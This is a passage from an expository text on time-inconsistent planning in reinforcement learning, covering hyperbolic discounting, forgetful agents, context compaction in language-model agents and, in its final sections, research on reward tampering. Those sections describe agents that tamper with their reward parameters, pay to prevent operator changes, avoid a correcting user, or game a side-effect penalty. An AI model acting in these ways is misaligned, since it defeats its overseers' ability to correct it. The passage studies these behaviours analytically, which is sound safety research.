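Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, explain why this reasoning fails for inconsistent agents. A round need not improve anything, because the goal is a policy that the later selves will follow, not a higher value. There is also no known optimal value to measure progress against. Huang and colleagues instead prove that the difference between successive rounds shrinks exponentially, so the policies converge, and that they converge to an equilibrium. Their proof covers continuous-time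 tasks with a fixed end, where the agent's actions steer the state but don't change how much random noise affects it.

They rely on *entropy regularisation*, which gives the agent a bonus, scaled by λ, for choosing at random. The agent then takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/λ), so a small change in the values causes only a small change in the policy, whereas without the bonus it could make the agent switch from one action to another. The resulting equilibrium takes the bonus into account, so it is only approximately an equilibrium of the original task.

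In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) prove that tasks without a deadline have an equilibrium for every size of entropy bonus. As the bonus shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original task, possibly a randomised one. Policy iteration converges exponentially fast if the discounting is strong enough. They illustrate this with a six-state task in which a reward n steps away has weight ½(0.85)ⁿ + ½(0.10)ⁿ.

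When discounting is weak, policy iteration can fail even in a task with only two states. Cao and Wang's example is almost exactly the host's kitchen without a deadline, with all the costs divided by ten. Cleaning costs 6 and leaving the kitchen dirty costs 2. A cost n steps ahead has weight ½(0.99)ⁿ + ½(0.01)ⁿ, so the agent counts present costs in full and those in the near future at about half.

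Suppose the current policy is to clean at once. A dirty kitchen tomorrow then costs about 3.04 as weighted today. Leaving it tonight costs 2 + 3.04 = 5.04, less than the 6 for cleaning, so the program switches to a policy of almost never cleaning. Under that policy, a dirty kitchen tomorrow costs more than 50, so the program switches back. It alternates between the two policies forever. Yet the task has exactly one equilibrium once the bonus is included. At that equilibrium, tomorrow's cost is very close to 4, so the agent is nearly indifferent between cleaning and waiting, and it cleans a little under half the time.

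A smaller bonus brings the result closer to an equilibrium of the original task, but Cao and Wang's convergence proof then requires stronger discounting. Anyone using the method has to balance these two sources of error.

### Small inconsistencies cost little

A computer rounds 0.9³⁰ slightly when storing it, so even an exponential discounter's weights are never exactly proportional from one date to the next. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such errors cause little loss for an agent that follows its best current plan at each step, whether or not this agrees with its earlier plans. The loss is the value of the best plan minus the value of what the agent actually does, both measured by the weights it had at the start.

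To bound this loss, compare the lists of weights at two successive dates. For every date still to come, take the difference between the two weights, ignoring its sign, and add up these differences. Call the total Δₖ for dates k and k + 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

loss ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ₋₁,

where t is a date after which the rewards are worth at most ε by the starting weights.

Lattimore and Hutter apply this to a planner that has consistent weights but can search only N steps ahead. Each time it moves forward one step, its search reaches one new date, so Δₖ is just the weight of that date. The loss is at most the sum of roughly N weights, starting where the first search ends. With γ = 0.9 and N = 50, this bound is about 0.05, and the best possible return is about 9. With N = 10, the bound is about 2 and the best possible return is about 6. Searching a fixed number of steps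 ahead is therefore safe if the search is long enough that the rewards beyond it carry little weight.

The bound doesn't protect the agent with the two-step window. That agent doesn't discount within its window, so each new date enters with a full weight of 1, and the bound is larger than anything the agent could lose. The bound can't be much tighter in general, because Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the loss comes very close to it.

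### Hyperbolic weights from an uncertain risk

Exponential discounting can represent a constant risk that the task will end. In 1998, Peter Sozou asked what happens if the agent doesn't know how large that risk is. Fedus and colleagues restate his argument. Let λ now stand for the *hazard rate*, the risk per unit of time that the task ends before the agent can collect its reward. The chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). If the agent knows λ, this is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ).

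Suppose instead that the agent thinks low hazards more likely than high ones, with probabilities that follow the exponential density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average hazard is then k. To find its overall chance of surviving to time t, the agent averages over all the possible hazards:

∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic weight. It levels off because an agent that lasts a long time is probably in one of the safer worlds. The same thing happens with only two possible worlds. If the agent is equally likely to be in a world where it survives each step with probability 0.9 or one where that probability is 0.5, its chance of surviving the first step is 70 per cent. If it does, its chance of surviving the next is about 76 per cent.

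This might seem to make hyperbolic discounting, and the changes of mind that go with it, a reasonable response to uncertainty. But an agent that has survived for a while has learned something about the hazard. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, its average estimate falls from k to k/(1 + kt) after surviving to time t. Its weight on a reward n steps further on is then

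1/(1 + kn/(1 + kt)) = (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + n)).

At the start, the agent's weight on a reward at the same date was 1/(1 + k(t + n)). The new weight is the old one multiplied by 1 + kt, whatever n is. This satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition, so the agent is consistent.

In the example with k = 0.8, an agent that survives the step to s₁ lowers its estimate of the hazard from 0.8 to 0.44. Waiting one more step for the 300 is now worth 300/1.44, or about 208, which is more than 200, so the agent waits as planned. An agent that resets its estimate to 0.8 is inconsistent because it ignores the evidence from its survival. It values waiting at 166.7 and takes the 200.

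The hyperbolic weights come from a hazard that persists, so the agent can learn about it by surviving. Resetting would make sense if the world drew a new hazard at every step, because the agent could then learn nothing about future hazards from having survived. But the chance of surviving each step would then be the same, 1/1.8, and the correct weights would be exponential.

The same reasoning applies to a standard illustration of hyperbolic discounting. Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today but would choose the larger sum if the dates were 365 and 366 days away. Someone who doubts the stranger's promise can consistently make both choices. If the promise has held for a year, she has good reason to trust it for one more day, so she will still want to wait on day 365. She is inconsistent only if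 she takes the million that day.

### Learning agents with hyperbolic weights

Many reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation for exponential discounting, which hyperbolically discounted values don't satisfy. Fedus and colleagues showed that an agent can still compute these values by learning a separate set of values for each of many exponential discount factors and then combining them. This works because a hyperbolic weight is an average of exponential weights with different discount factors.

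They first tested the method in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Longer paths pay more, but an unknown hazard, redrawn for each episode, may end the episode on the way. When the agent's assumptions about the hazard were right, its estimates of the paths' values had an average squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. When the hazard came from a different distribution, the advantage nearly disappeared, with errors of 0.235 for the method and 0.266 for the best single factor. The agent makes only one choice in Pathworld, at the start, so the test cannot show whether its weights are consistent.

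In Atari video games, the agent chooses again at every step. The hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 games, but an agent that learned values over the same horizons and acted on exponentially discounted ones did about as well. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from learning over several horizons at once rather than from hyperbolic discounting.

Moghimi and colleagues identify an inconsistency in this design. At every step, the agent applies the full hyperbolic curve again from the beginning, so its objective "resets at every time step". They instead count each delay from the start of the episode. If dₜ is the weight on a reward t steps after the start, the values satisfy a Bellman equation in which the discount factor changes with time:

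Qₜ(s, a) = R(s, a) + (dₜ₊₁/dₜ) maxₐ′ Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′)

Here Qₜ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s at time t and acting optimally afterwards, R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next state. In the example, the agent at s₁ multiplies the 300 by 0.385/0.556, which again gives about 208, so it waits. Measuring delays from the start therefore has the same effect as updating a belief about the hazard. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) develops a theory of this kind in continuous time for arbitrary discount functions, including those that arise when a task ends at a random time.

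Moghimi and colleagues compared the two designs on 50 Atari games. The consistent agent did better in 39 of them, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. It also did considerably better than an agent that could see the time but still reset its objective, so the extra information alone does not explain the result. They trained each agent only three times per game and for a fifth of the usual number of frames.

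To avoid resetting, an agent needs information that the current state may not contain. It needs the current time if it counts from the start of the episode, or a memory of how long it has survived if it updates its belief about the hazard. If its policy can use only what it sees at s₁, and s₁ looks the same at every date, the agent cannot do either.

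## What happens when the agent cannot see or remember everything relevant?

The proof by replacement requires the agent to recognise the situation in which a better continuation is available. An agent that sees only part of the state can still do this if it remembers its past observations and actions, but an agent that forgets them may not be able to.

### Hidden information alone does no harm

In the *tiger problem*, a standard test for planning programs, an agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one of them, and each door is equally likely. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. Suppose that the agent must eventually open a door, which ends the episode, and that rewards are not discounted.

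This is a *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP, in which the agent receives observations that need not reveal the state. The agent can't base its actions on where the tiger is, but it can base them on its *belief state*, the probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has observed and done so far. Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. When the agent hears a growl from the left, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

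b′ = 0.85b / (0.85b + 0.15(1 − b))

Starting from 0.5, one growl from the left raises b to 0.85, a second to 0.97 and a third to 0.995. A growl from the right cancels one from the left, so the agent only needs to remember which side has had more growls and how many more.

The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation, so the belief meets the requirement for a state in an MDP. Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, give the Bellman equation for this MDP over beliefs:

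v(b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) v(b′) ]

The first sum averages the immediate reward over the hidden states. The second averages the value of the next belief over the observations o that the agent might receive.

The proof by replacement now works with beliefs in place of states. If the agent could do better from some belief, it could have included the improvement in its original plan, because it would know when it had reached that belief. An optimal policy that uses the whole history, or the belief calculated from it, is therefore time-consistent.

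In this version of the tiger problem, the best plan is to listen until one side is ahead by three growls and then open the other door. This plan is worth about 5.2 at the start. When one side is ahead by two, opening the other door is worth 6.7 and listening again is worth 7.8, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the next growl comes from the opposite side, the agent has to listen for longer, but its plan already covers that case.

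Cohen and Parmentier cite proofs that finding such a plan is PSPACE-hard when the task has a fixed length, so computer scientists believe no fast method can solve the problem in general. With discounting and no end date, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case. The difficulty of finding an optimal policy doesn't affect its consistency.

### Policies that use only the latest observation

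A *memoryless policy* chooses each action from the current observation alone. In the tiger problem, a memoryless agent that hears a growl cannot recall whether earlier growls came from the same door. Its best policy is to listen once and open the door opposite the growl, which is worth −7.5.

Forgetting can also make the best available plan time-inconsistent. Suppose a delivery robot collects a parcel that is equally likely to be for the north or the south of a town. At the depot it reads the label and can either hand the parcel to a colleague, for a reward of 20, or drive on. If it drives on, it reaches a junction where it must turn north or south, but by then it has forgotten the label. Delivering a north parcel correctly earns a reward of 30, delivering a south parcel correctly earns 40, and taking either to the wrong side earns −10.

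| Plan | North parcel | South parcel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over north parcels, always turn south | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Hand over south parcels, always turn north | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Remember the label and deliver every parcel | 30 | 40 | 35 |

Without memory, the best plan is to hand over north parcels and always turn south. But when the robot reads a north label, this plan earns 20, while driving on and turning north would earn 30. The plan that was best at the start is no longer best, even though the rewards haven't changed and the robot doesn't discount.

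The proof by replacement fails here because the robot cannot carry out the hybrid plan. That plan requires turning north with a north parcel and south with a south parcel, but at the junction the robot doesn't know which parcel it has.

Whether the robot should act on its change of mind depends on whether it will still have its new intention when it reaches the junction. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, discuss an officer who can see a battlefield and cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery, but may still be able to send an order to fire. In the same way, a person may forget a detailed report and remember only what it led them to decide. If the robot can carry the order "turn north" to the junction, it could have planned from the start to carry an order with every parcel. That plan is worth 35 and is time-consistent. If the robot cannot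 carry an order, it will turn south as usual, and it will lose 10 by driving on with a north parcel.

A forgetful agent's best decision at one step can also depend on its decisions at earlier steps, which is not the case in an ordinary MDP. If the robot changes what it does at the depot, different parcels reach the junction, and a different turn may become best there. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, therefore improve a memoryless policy one time step at a time, recalculating after each change. Their method never makes the policy worse, but it stops when no change at a single step would help, so it may miss the best policy. It would stop at the robot's plan worth 25, even though changing both decisions would raise the value to 30. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which is generally less hard than solving the full POMDP but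 still impractical for large problems.

How much an agent loses by having no memory varies greatly between problems. Cohen and Parmentier note that problems can be constructed in which the best memoryless policy is arbitrarily worse than the best policy that uses the history. They also tested a public library of problems, each over 20 steps, and report that the best memoryless policy came within 20 per cent of the optimum on 60 per cent of them and matched it on a few. In the usual tiger problem, which restarts after the agent opens a door, the memoryless policy lost points overall, while the upper bound on the optimum was positive.

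They also found a use for memoryless plans in agents that do have a memory. At each step, their method calculates the current belief from the whole history, then finds the best plan for the next few steps, assuming that later decisions will use only the latest observation. The agent takes the first action of this plan and repeats the process at the next step. On discounted tasks without an end date, this policy came within 20 per cent of the optimum on about 60 per cent of the problems and was competitive with a leading POMDP solver. The agent often departs from its earlier plans because each was the best only among plans that forget the history, and the agent still remembers it when it replans. These departures don't imply that its preferences have changed.

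### The absent-minded driver

A driver is about to leave a bar for home. Taking the first exit from the highway is worth 0, taking the second gets him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Piccione and Rubinstein, who introduced the example, call this *absent-mindedness*, meaning that the agent can face the same decision twice in one episode without knowing it.

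The driver must use the same rule at both exits. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Unlike an agent in an ordinary MDP, the driver gains from randomising, because only randomising lets him sometimes act differently at two exits he can't tell apart.

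Suppose he sets out with this plan and comes to an exit. In 30 such trips he would see the first exit 30 times and the second 20 times, so he gives a probability of 0.6 to being at the first. He now considers switching to some new p from here on. If he is at the first exit, the new rule is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p. On average it is worth

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

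This expected payoff is greatest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8. Keeping to the planned p = 2/3 gives only 1.6. The driver therefore seems to have a reason to exit more often than he planned, even though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed. This is Piccione and Rubinstein's claim of inconsistency. Two reasonable principles conflict here, that he should keep his plan if nothing has changed and that he should maximise his expected payoff given what he now believes.

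If he followed the new advice at every exit, his average payoff per trip would fall from 4/3 to 1. The calculation is a poor guide to a general rule because it uses the old plan's probability of 0.4 for being at the second exit. A driver who continues only a third of the time reaches the second exit less often, so at any exit he sees, that probability should be 0.25. If he recalculates with 0.25, he gets p = 1/2, and if he keeps recalculating, he settles at p = 4/9, where the calculation no longer changes his rule. He is then consistent in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, but his plan is worth only about 1.19.

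Even the plan with p = 2/3 looks better at an exit, where it is worth 1.6, than at the bar, where it is worth 1.33. Piccione and Rubinstein report Grove and Halpern's observation that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair offer to cancel the trip before he left but would refuse it at an exit. The values differ because he can make the calculation twice on a trip that reaches the second exit, so such trips count twice, and they are the only ones with a nonzero payoff. Grove and Halpern show that the difference disappears if each trip's weight is divided between the exits it reaches.

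### Controlling only the present choice

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency. When the driver is at one exit, he can decide only what to do there. He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed and ask whether a different choice at this one would help.

Let q be the probability that he continues at the other exit, and p the probability that he continues at this one. He is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + q), so his expected payoff is

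[p(4(1 − q) + q) + q(4(1 − p) + p)] / (1 + q)

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* calculates that raising p changes the driver's expected payoff at a rate of (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). He should therefore continue for certain if q is below 2/3 and exit for certain if q is above 2/3. At q = 2/3 the rate is zero and his expected payoff is 1.6 whatever he does, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. According to *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by the same three economists, any decision that is optimal when planning is also optimal when acting. The reverse does not always hold, as the robot's plan worth 25 shows.

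Piccione and Rubinstein accept that these assumptions remove the paradox, but they see no reason to treat them as the only reasonable ones. The driver knows he will reason the same way at both exits, so they ask why he should believe that changing his mind at one exit gives him no information about what he does at the other. Arbital raises a different difficulty. At q = 2/3 every choice looks equally good to the driver, so the calculation gives him no reason to continue with probability 2/3 in particular.

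The reply also works only if the driver can randomise. If he can't, his best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1. When he sees an exit, he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving would give him 0 or 4, an average of 2. He now wants to abandon his plan, even if he controls only the present choice. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this case.

The disagreement is partly about which alternatives the driver should compare with his plan. The plan p = 2/3 fails if he compares it with other whole policies, as the definition of time consistency used so far requires, but it passes if he considers only changes at a single exit, and is therefore an equilibrium policy. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that decision theory alone can't settle the matter, and they agree with the economist Ken Binmore that it will remain unclear until there are good algorithmic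 models of decision-makers.

A reinforcement learning program is such a model. Suppose a program stores a single number p, uses it at every exit, and adjusts it in whichever direction raises the average score of complete trips. The slope of 4p − 3p² is 4 − 6p, which has the same sign as the rate in Aumann and colleagues' calculation when p and q are equal. The program therefore settles at 2/3 and never does the calculation that led the driver to 1/3. A program that replanned at each exit from its current belief could end up at 4/9 instead.

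### Do people change their plans at the exit?

In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) tested whether people behave as Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation predicts. They showed 144 students in Jena road maps with different payoffs and background colours. In the planning stage, each student filled an imaginary urn for each map with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". A computer drew from the same urn at both exits, so the proportion of "continue" balls served as p.

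In the action stage, every map appeared twice among 144 decisions, and the students filled a new urn each time. With so many similar maps, they could rarely tell whether they had seen one before. In half the sessions, the first urn applied to the first exit and the second urn to the second exit. In the other half, the computer assigned the two urns to the exits at random, so that memory could not help.

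Ten sets of payoffs had the structure of the driver's problem. For all ten, and in all four versions of the experiment, the students put in fewer "continue" balls on average in the action stage than in the planning stage. The difference was statistically significant in 37 of the 40 comparisons. The average chance of continuing was 69 per cent of its planned level when the exits came in order and 85 per cent when the computer assigned them at random.

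One set of maps used the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten. In one group, the students planned to continue 78 per cent of the time on these maps but then did so 44 per cent of the time. The best plan is to continue 67 per cent of the time, and recalculating from that plan would give 33 per cent. A driver who used the students' planned average at both exits would earn about 12.9, compared with about 11.8 for their later average, so the change made them worse off.

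The students may not have reasoned as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver does. In some sessions, Levati and colleagues asked them to guess which exit they were at. Students who guessed the second put in fewer "continue" balls, even when the computer's random assignment made their guess no better than a coin toss. On another map, where the best rule was always to exit, they continued 2 per cent of the time when planning and 23 per cent when acting. Continuing on that map makes sense only for someone who knows they are at the second exit, so some of the inconsistency may come from treating a guess as knowledge. Whatever the reason, people departed from their plans in the predicted direction without learning anything new.

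### Benchmarks for forgetful agents

Until recently, researchers studied forgetful agents mostly with pen and paper. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first set of benchmarks for them, with 61 problems. Some of the problems model privacy rules that require a system to delete what it has learned about a person. Others model safety tests in which an AI agent acts in a simulation. Such a test works only if the agent can't tell the simulation from the real world, so the testers deliberately make the agent absent-minded by having it forget whether it has already been tested.

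For the driver, finding the best plan means maximising 4p − 3p². Tewolde and colleagues explain that every problem of this type requires maximising a polynomial, whose degree grows with the number of times the agent can meet the same decision. This maximisation is NP-hard, and a leading commercial solver failed on all but the smallest of their problems. They therefore look for strategies that the agent can't improve by deviating once and leaving everything else unchanged, which is the test that Aumann and colleagues apply to the driver.

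The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that raises the value fastest. Tewolde and colleagues compared it with *regret matching*. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. Regret matching was consistently faster, often by orders of magnitude, and found strategies at least as good. Both methods can still stop at a strategy like the robot's plan worth 25, which passes the test for single deviations even though a better plan exists.

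### When a language-model agent acts on a summary

For a language-model agent, the transcript of a task can serve as the history. If it contains everything the agent has read and done, the agent's policy can depend on all of it. The agent may not know what is in a file it hasn't opened, but hidden information of this kind, like the position of the tiger, doesn't make an optimal policy inconsistent. In practice, models use information less reliably when the text is very long, so a full transcript doesn't guarantee that the agent uses everything in it.

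A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once. When the transcript approaches this limit, many agents use *context compaction*, which replaces it with a summary so that the agent can continue. From then on, the agent acts on the summary and usually a few of its most recent steps.

Whether the policy stays consistent depends on what the summary leaves out. In the tiger problem, "the left is ahead by two" is enough, because it gives the agent the same belief as the full list of growls. With "there were several growls", the agent could not follow its plan, because it would not know which side the growls came from. The delivery robot could deliver the parcel with a summary containing only "turn north", but if the road north were closed, it would also need to know why it had been going that way.

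A summary can also make an agent absent-minded. Suppose an agent repairing a program plans to try a simple fix and, if that fails, to rewrite the faulty function. The fix fails, but the summary leaves out the attempt. The agent may then try the same fix again because it can't tell that it has already done so. With the full transcript, it would have gone on to the rewrite as planned.

The agent can protect itself by storing information where compaction doesn't touch it, such as in a file of notes. If the driver could put a coin on the dashboard when he passed the first exit, he would get 4 on every trip. Like Strotz's planner who binds himself, he would give up some of his payoff in advance for a reliable reminder. He would give up as much as 2⅔, the difference between 4 and the 4/3 he can expect without it.

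*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write better summaries. When the agent has little room left in its context window, it summarises the goal, what it has done and observed, unresolved errors and likely next steps. It then continues from the summary and, normally, its last two steps. At the end of the task, the training algorithm adjusts both the actions and the summaries using the same reward, which is based on whether the agent solved the task.

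The test used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, solved 66.4 per cent after this training. Without the training, and with compaction used only during testing, it solved 59.8 per cent. A version trained and tested with a context window twice as long and no compaction solved 64.0 per cent, so acting on summaries does not necessarily make an agent less successful.

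The quality of the summaries made a large difference. When Li and colleagues kept a smaller model as the agent and had different models write its summaries, its success rate ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 per cent. Training with full transcripts did not always prepare a model to work from summaries. After ordinary reinforcement learning without compaction, the smaller model solved 52.5 per cent of the tasks, but only 48.2 per cent when the researchers turned compaction on. The larger model did better with compaction on.

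A reward for the final result gives little indication of which summary helped, because many actions come between the summary and the result. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct signal. After a compaction, it compares the model's next-word probabilities given the summary with those given the original history. The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Training rewards summaries that keep this divergence small. It also moves the model's later actions towards those it would have taken with the full history.

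Qwen3.5-4B, a small model limited to 32,000 tokens at a time, solved 51.1 per cent of SWE-bench Verified when trained with RECAP, compared with 46.8 per cent when trained on the task reward alone. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research with a search tool, it scored 62.8 per cent against 58.2. Rewarding the summaries without adjusting the later actions lowered the score on BrowseComp-Plus by 1.5 points and raised it on SWE-bench Verified by 1.1. The agent benefited most when it learned both to write summaries that preserve its behaviour and to act on them as it would on the full record.

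RECAP's training signal comes close to measuring whether an agent keeps to its plan across a compaction. If the divergence were zero, the agent would continue exactly as it would have with the full transcript. It would then be as consistent as it was before the compaction, but no more so, since an agent can change its plan even when it has the full transcript.

Both Li and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues report task success, not time consistency. An agent may drop its plan after a compaction and still solve the task another way, or keep to a bad plan and fail. To measure consistency, researchers could copy an agent just before a compaction, let one copy continue from the transcript and the other from the summary, and compare what they do next. They would need to repeat this many times, because even two copies with the same transcript can choose differently by chance.

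## What happens when the reward changes during an episode?

A forgetful agent can abandon its plan even if its reward never changes. If someone changes the reward during an episode, an agent that remembers everything can abandon its plan too. Whether that agent's best plan stays consistent depends on which reward function it uses to judge the future.

In the earlier example, the agent can stop at s₀ for 113 or move on to s₁, where it can take 200 at once or wait a step for 300. With a discount factor of 0.9, its best plan is to move on and wait, which is worth 243. Suppose an operator will change one of the rewards when the agent reaches s₁, and the agent can give up some reward at s₀ to cause or prevent the change.

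If the operator raises the 200 to 400, the agent at s₁ will take the 400, because waiting is worth only 270. At s₀, an agent that counts the reward it will actually receive values this at 0.9 × 400 = 360, so it would pay up to 117 to bring the change about. An agent that judges the future by its reward function at s₀ still values the early money at 200. If it foresees that it will take that money, it values its future at only 0.9 × 200 = 180 and would pay up to 63 to stop the operator. If it ignores the coming change, it expects to wait for the 300 and pays nothing, but it takes the 400 when it reaches s₁.

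| Agent | Operator raises the 200 to 400 | Operator cuts the 300 to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the reward it will receive | Pays up to 117 to cause it | Pays up to 63 to prevent it |
| Foresees the change, judges by its present reward function | Pays up to 63 to prevent it | Pays up to 63 to prevent it |
| Ignores the change, judges by its present reward function | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

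The agent in the top row is time-consistent. Let θₜ be a parameter that determines the reward function at time t, so the reward in state s is R(s; θₜ). This agent maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over the remaining steps. If θ is part of the state, R is an ordinary reward function that never changes, and the proof by replacement applies.

The other two agents maximise the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ), where k is the step at which they are deciding. When θ changes, they judge all the remaining steps by the new value. This breaks the first of the four conditions for the proof, that the objective stays the same up to scale. Judged by the value of θ at s₀, the best plan for both agents is to wait for the 300, but neither carries it out if the operator raises the 200. The agent that foresees this is a sophisticated planner, and the one that ignores it is naive.

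### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare these three agents in a gridworld, a small map of squares that an agent moves around one step at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

Rₜ = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

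The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are θ_diamond = 1 and θ_rock = −1. By mistake, the agent starts with these values swapped. One square on the map represents the user, who sets both parameters to their intended values when the agent steps there. Each parameter also has its own square, and stepping on it switches that parameter between −1 and 1. The designers assume that the agent will neither avoid the user's square nor step on the parameter squares.

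A standard agent, which maximises the reward it receives, breaks these assumptions. It sets both parameters to 1, which Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering, and then collects both rocks and diamonds. The agent has no incentive to tamper if its reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

Designers can remove the incentive by having the agent score its possible futures with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by setting θ_diamond to 1, because its current function would still count each diamond as −1. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

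How the agent treats the user depends on whether it takes the coming change into account. An agent that does works backwards from the last step, calculating what it would do at each later step under each possible setting of the parameters. It finds that after visiting the user it would gather diamonds, which its current reward function penalises, so it avoids the user and the parameter squares and gathers rocks.

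The agent that ignores the change makes its plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions. It also sets out to gather rocks, but it has no reason to avoid the user. Once it steps on the user's square, its parameters change and it gathers diamonds as intended. If it has already pushed rocks into the goal area, it may push them out again to make room.

Suppose the map has one diamond and two rocks, and all three fit in the goal area. Once each agent has finished, its reward per step is as follows.

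| Agent | Final contents of the goal area | Reward received | Reward by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Foresees the change | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores the change | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that receives the least reward is the only one that does what its designers wanted, and the only one that carries out part of a plan and then reverses it.

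Everitt and colleagues explain the difference by tracing how an action can affect reward. For the standard agent, an action can change the parameter, which directly changes the next reward. An agent that uses its present reward function lacks this direct link. If it foresees the change, however, an action can still affect reward by a longer route, by changing the parameter, which changes a later action and then a later state, which is scored by the present function. If the agent ignores the change, this route is also missing. Without a route from an action through the parameter to the reward, the agent has no incentive to influence the parameter. A route does not guarantee an incentive, because the agent may gain nothing by using it.

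### Three assumptions

These conclusions depend on assumptions about the reward function and its surroundings.

1. The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read it, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. It would then be changing its reward function for the sake of their response.

2. The reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise an agent that foresees changes might alter its reward function to see how the user reacts, because the reaction could reveal something useful.

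3. The reward depends on the state of the world and not on what the reward function will be later. An agent that earned a point for every step on which θ_rock equalled 1 would want to control that parameter for its own sake.

Under all three assumptions, the only incentive an agent that foresees changes to its reward function can have regarding that function is to preserve it. An agent that ignores changes has no incentive to influence the function at all if just the first and third assumptions hold. The second is unnecessary if the agent also assumes that its later selves won't observe later reward functions, because it then expects to learn nothing from them. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will hold only partly in many settings.

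Neither design is always better. An agent that protects its reward function from accidental changes also resists corrections, while an agent that ignores possible changes allows both.

### Corrections as evidence

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that tries to maximise the intended reward function, which is fixed but unknown to it, and treats whatever the user does as evidence about that function. The intended function is then a hidden part of the state, like the position of the tiger. A correction from the user changes the agent's beliefs but not its objective, so an optimal plan based on those beliefs is time-consistent. In the gridworld, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect.

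Here a time-consistent agent seeks correction if it trusts the source. But its designers must specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so cannot learn the relationship from experience. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It may also value information so highly that it interrogates the user by force.

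Alternatively, the agent can adopt the reward function it would have had under a fixed, safe policy, such as going straight to the user and staying there. Its actual behaviour cannot change what would have happened under that policy, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating the user. But it must be able to predict what the user would have done, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

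### A penalty that moves with the agent

A reward can also shift because it depends on what the agent is currently able to do. To discourage side effects, designers may penalise actions that change how well the agent could pursue some other goal. In one version, the penalty at each step is the difference between how well it could pursue that goal after acting and after doing nothing. Both are measured from the agent's current state, so the baseline changes as that state changes.

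Suppose a robot earns 200 for reaching a blue button eight steps away, discounted at 0.9 per step. The penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button to the south, which would be worth 100. The direct route to the blue button starts seven steps from the red one, comes within three steps of it and ends seven steps away. The robot is penalized both for getting closer to the red button and for moving away again. These penalties add up to about 50 without discounting. The blue button's discounted reward is 86, which leaves about 36.

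Suppose the robot can instantly block its own southward movement for the next 31 steps. Doing so incurs a single penalty of about 45, because the red button is suddenly much further away. After that, walking brings the red button no closer than standing still would, so the direct route adds no further penalty. This leaves the robot with 41, so it blocks itself. It was never going to go south, so the block restricts only actions that the penalty assumes it could take.

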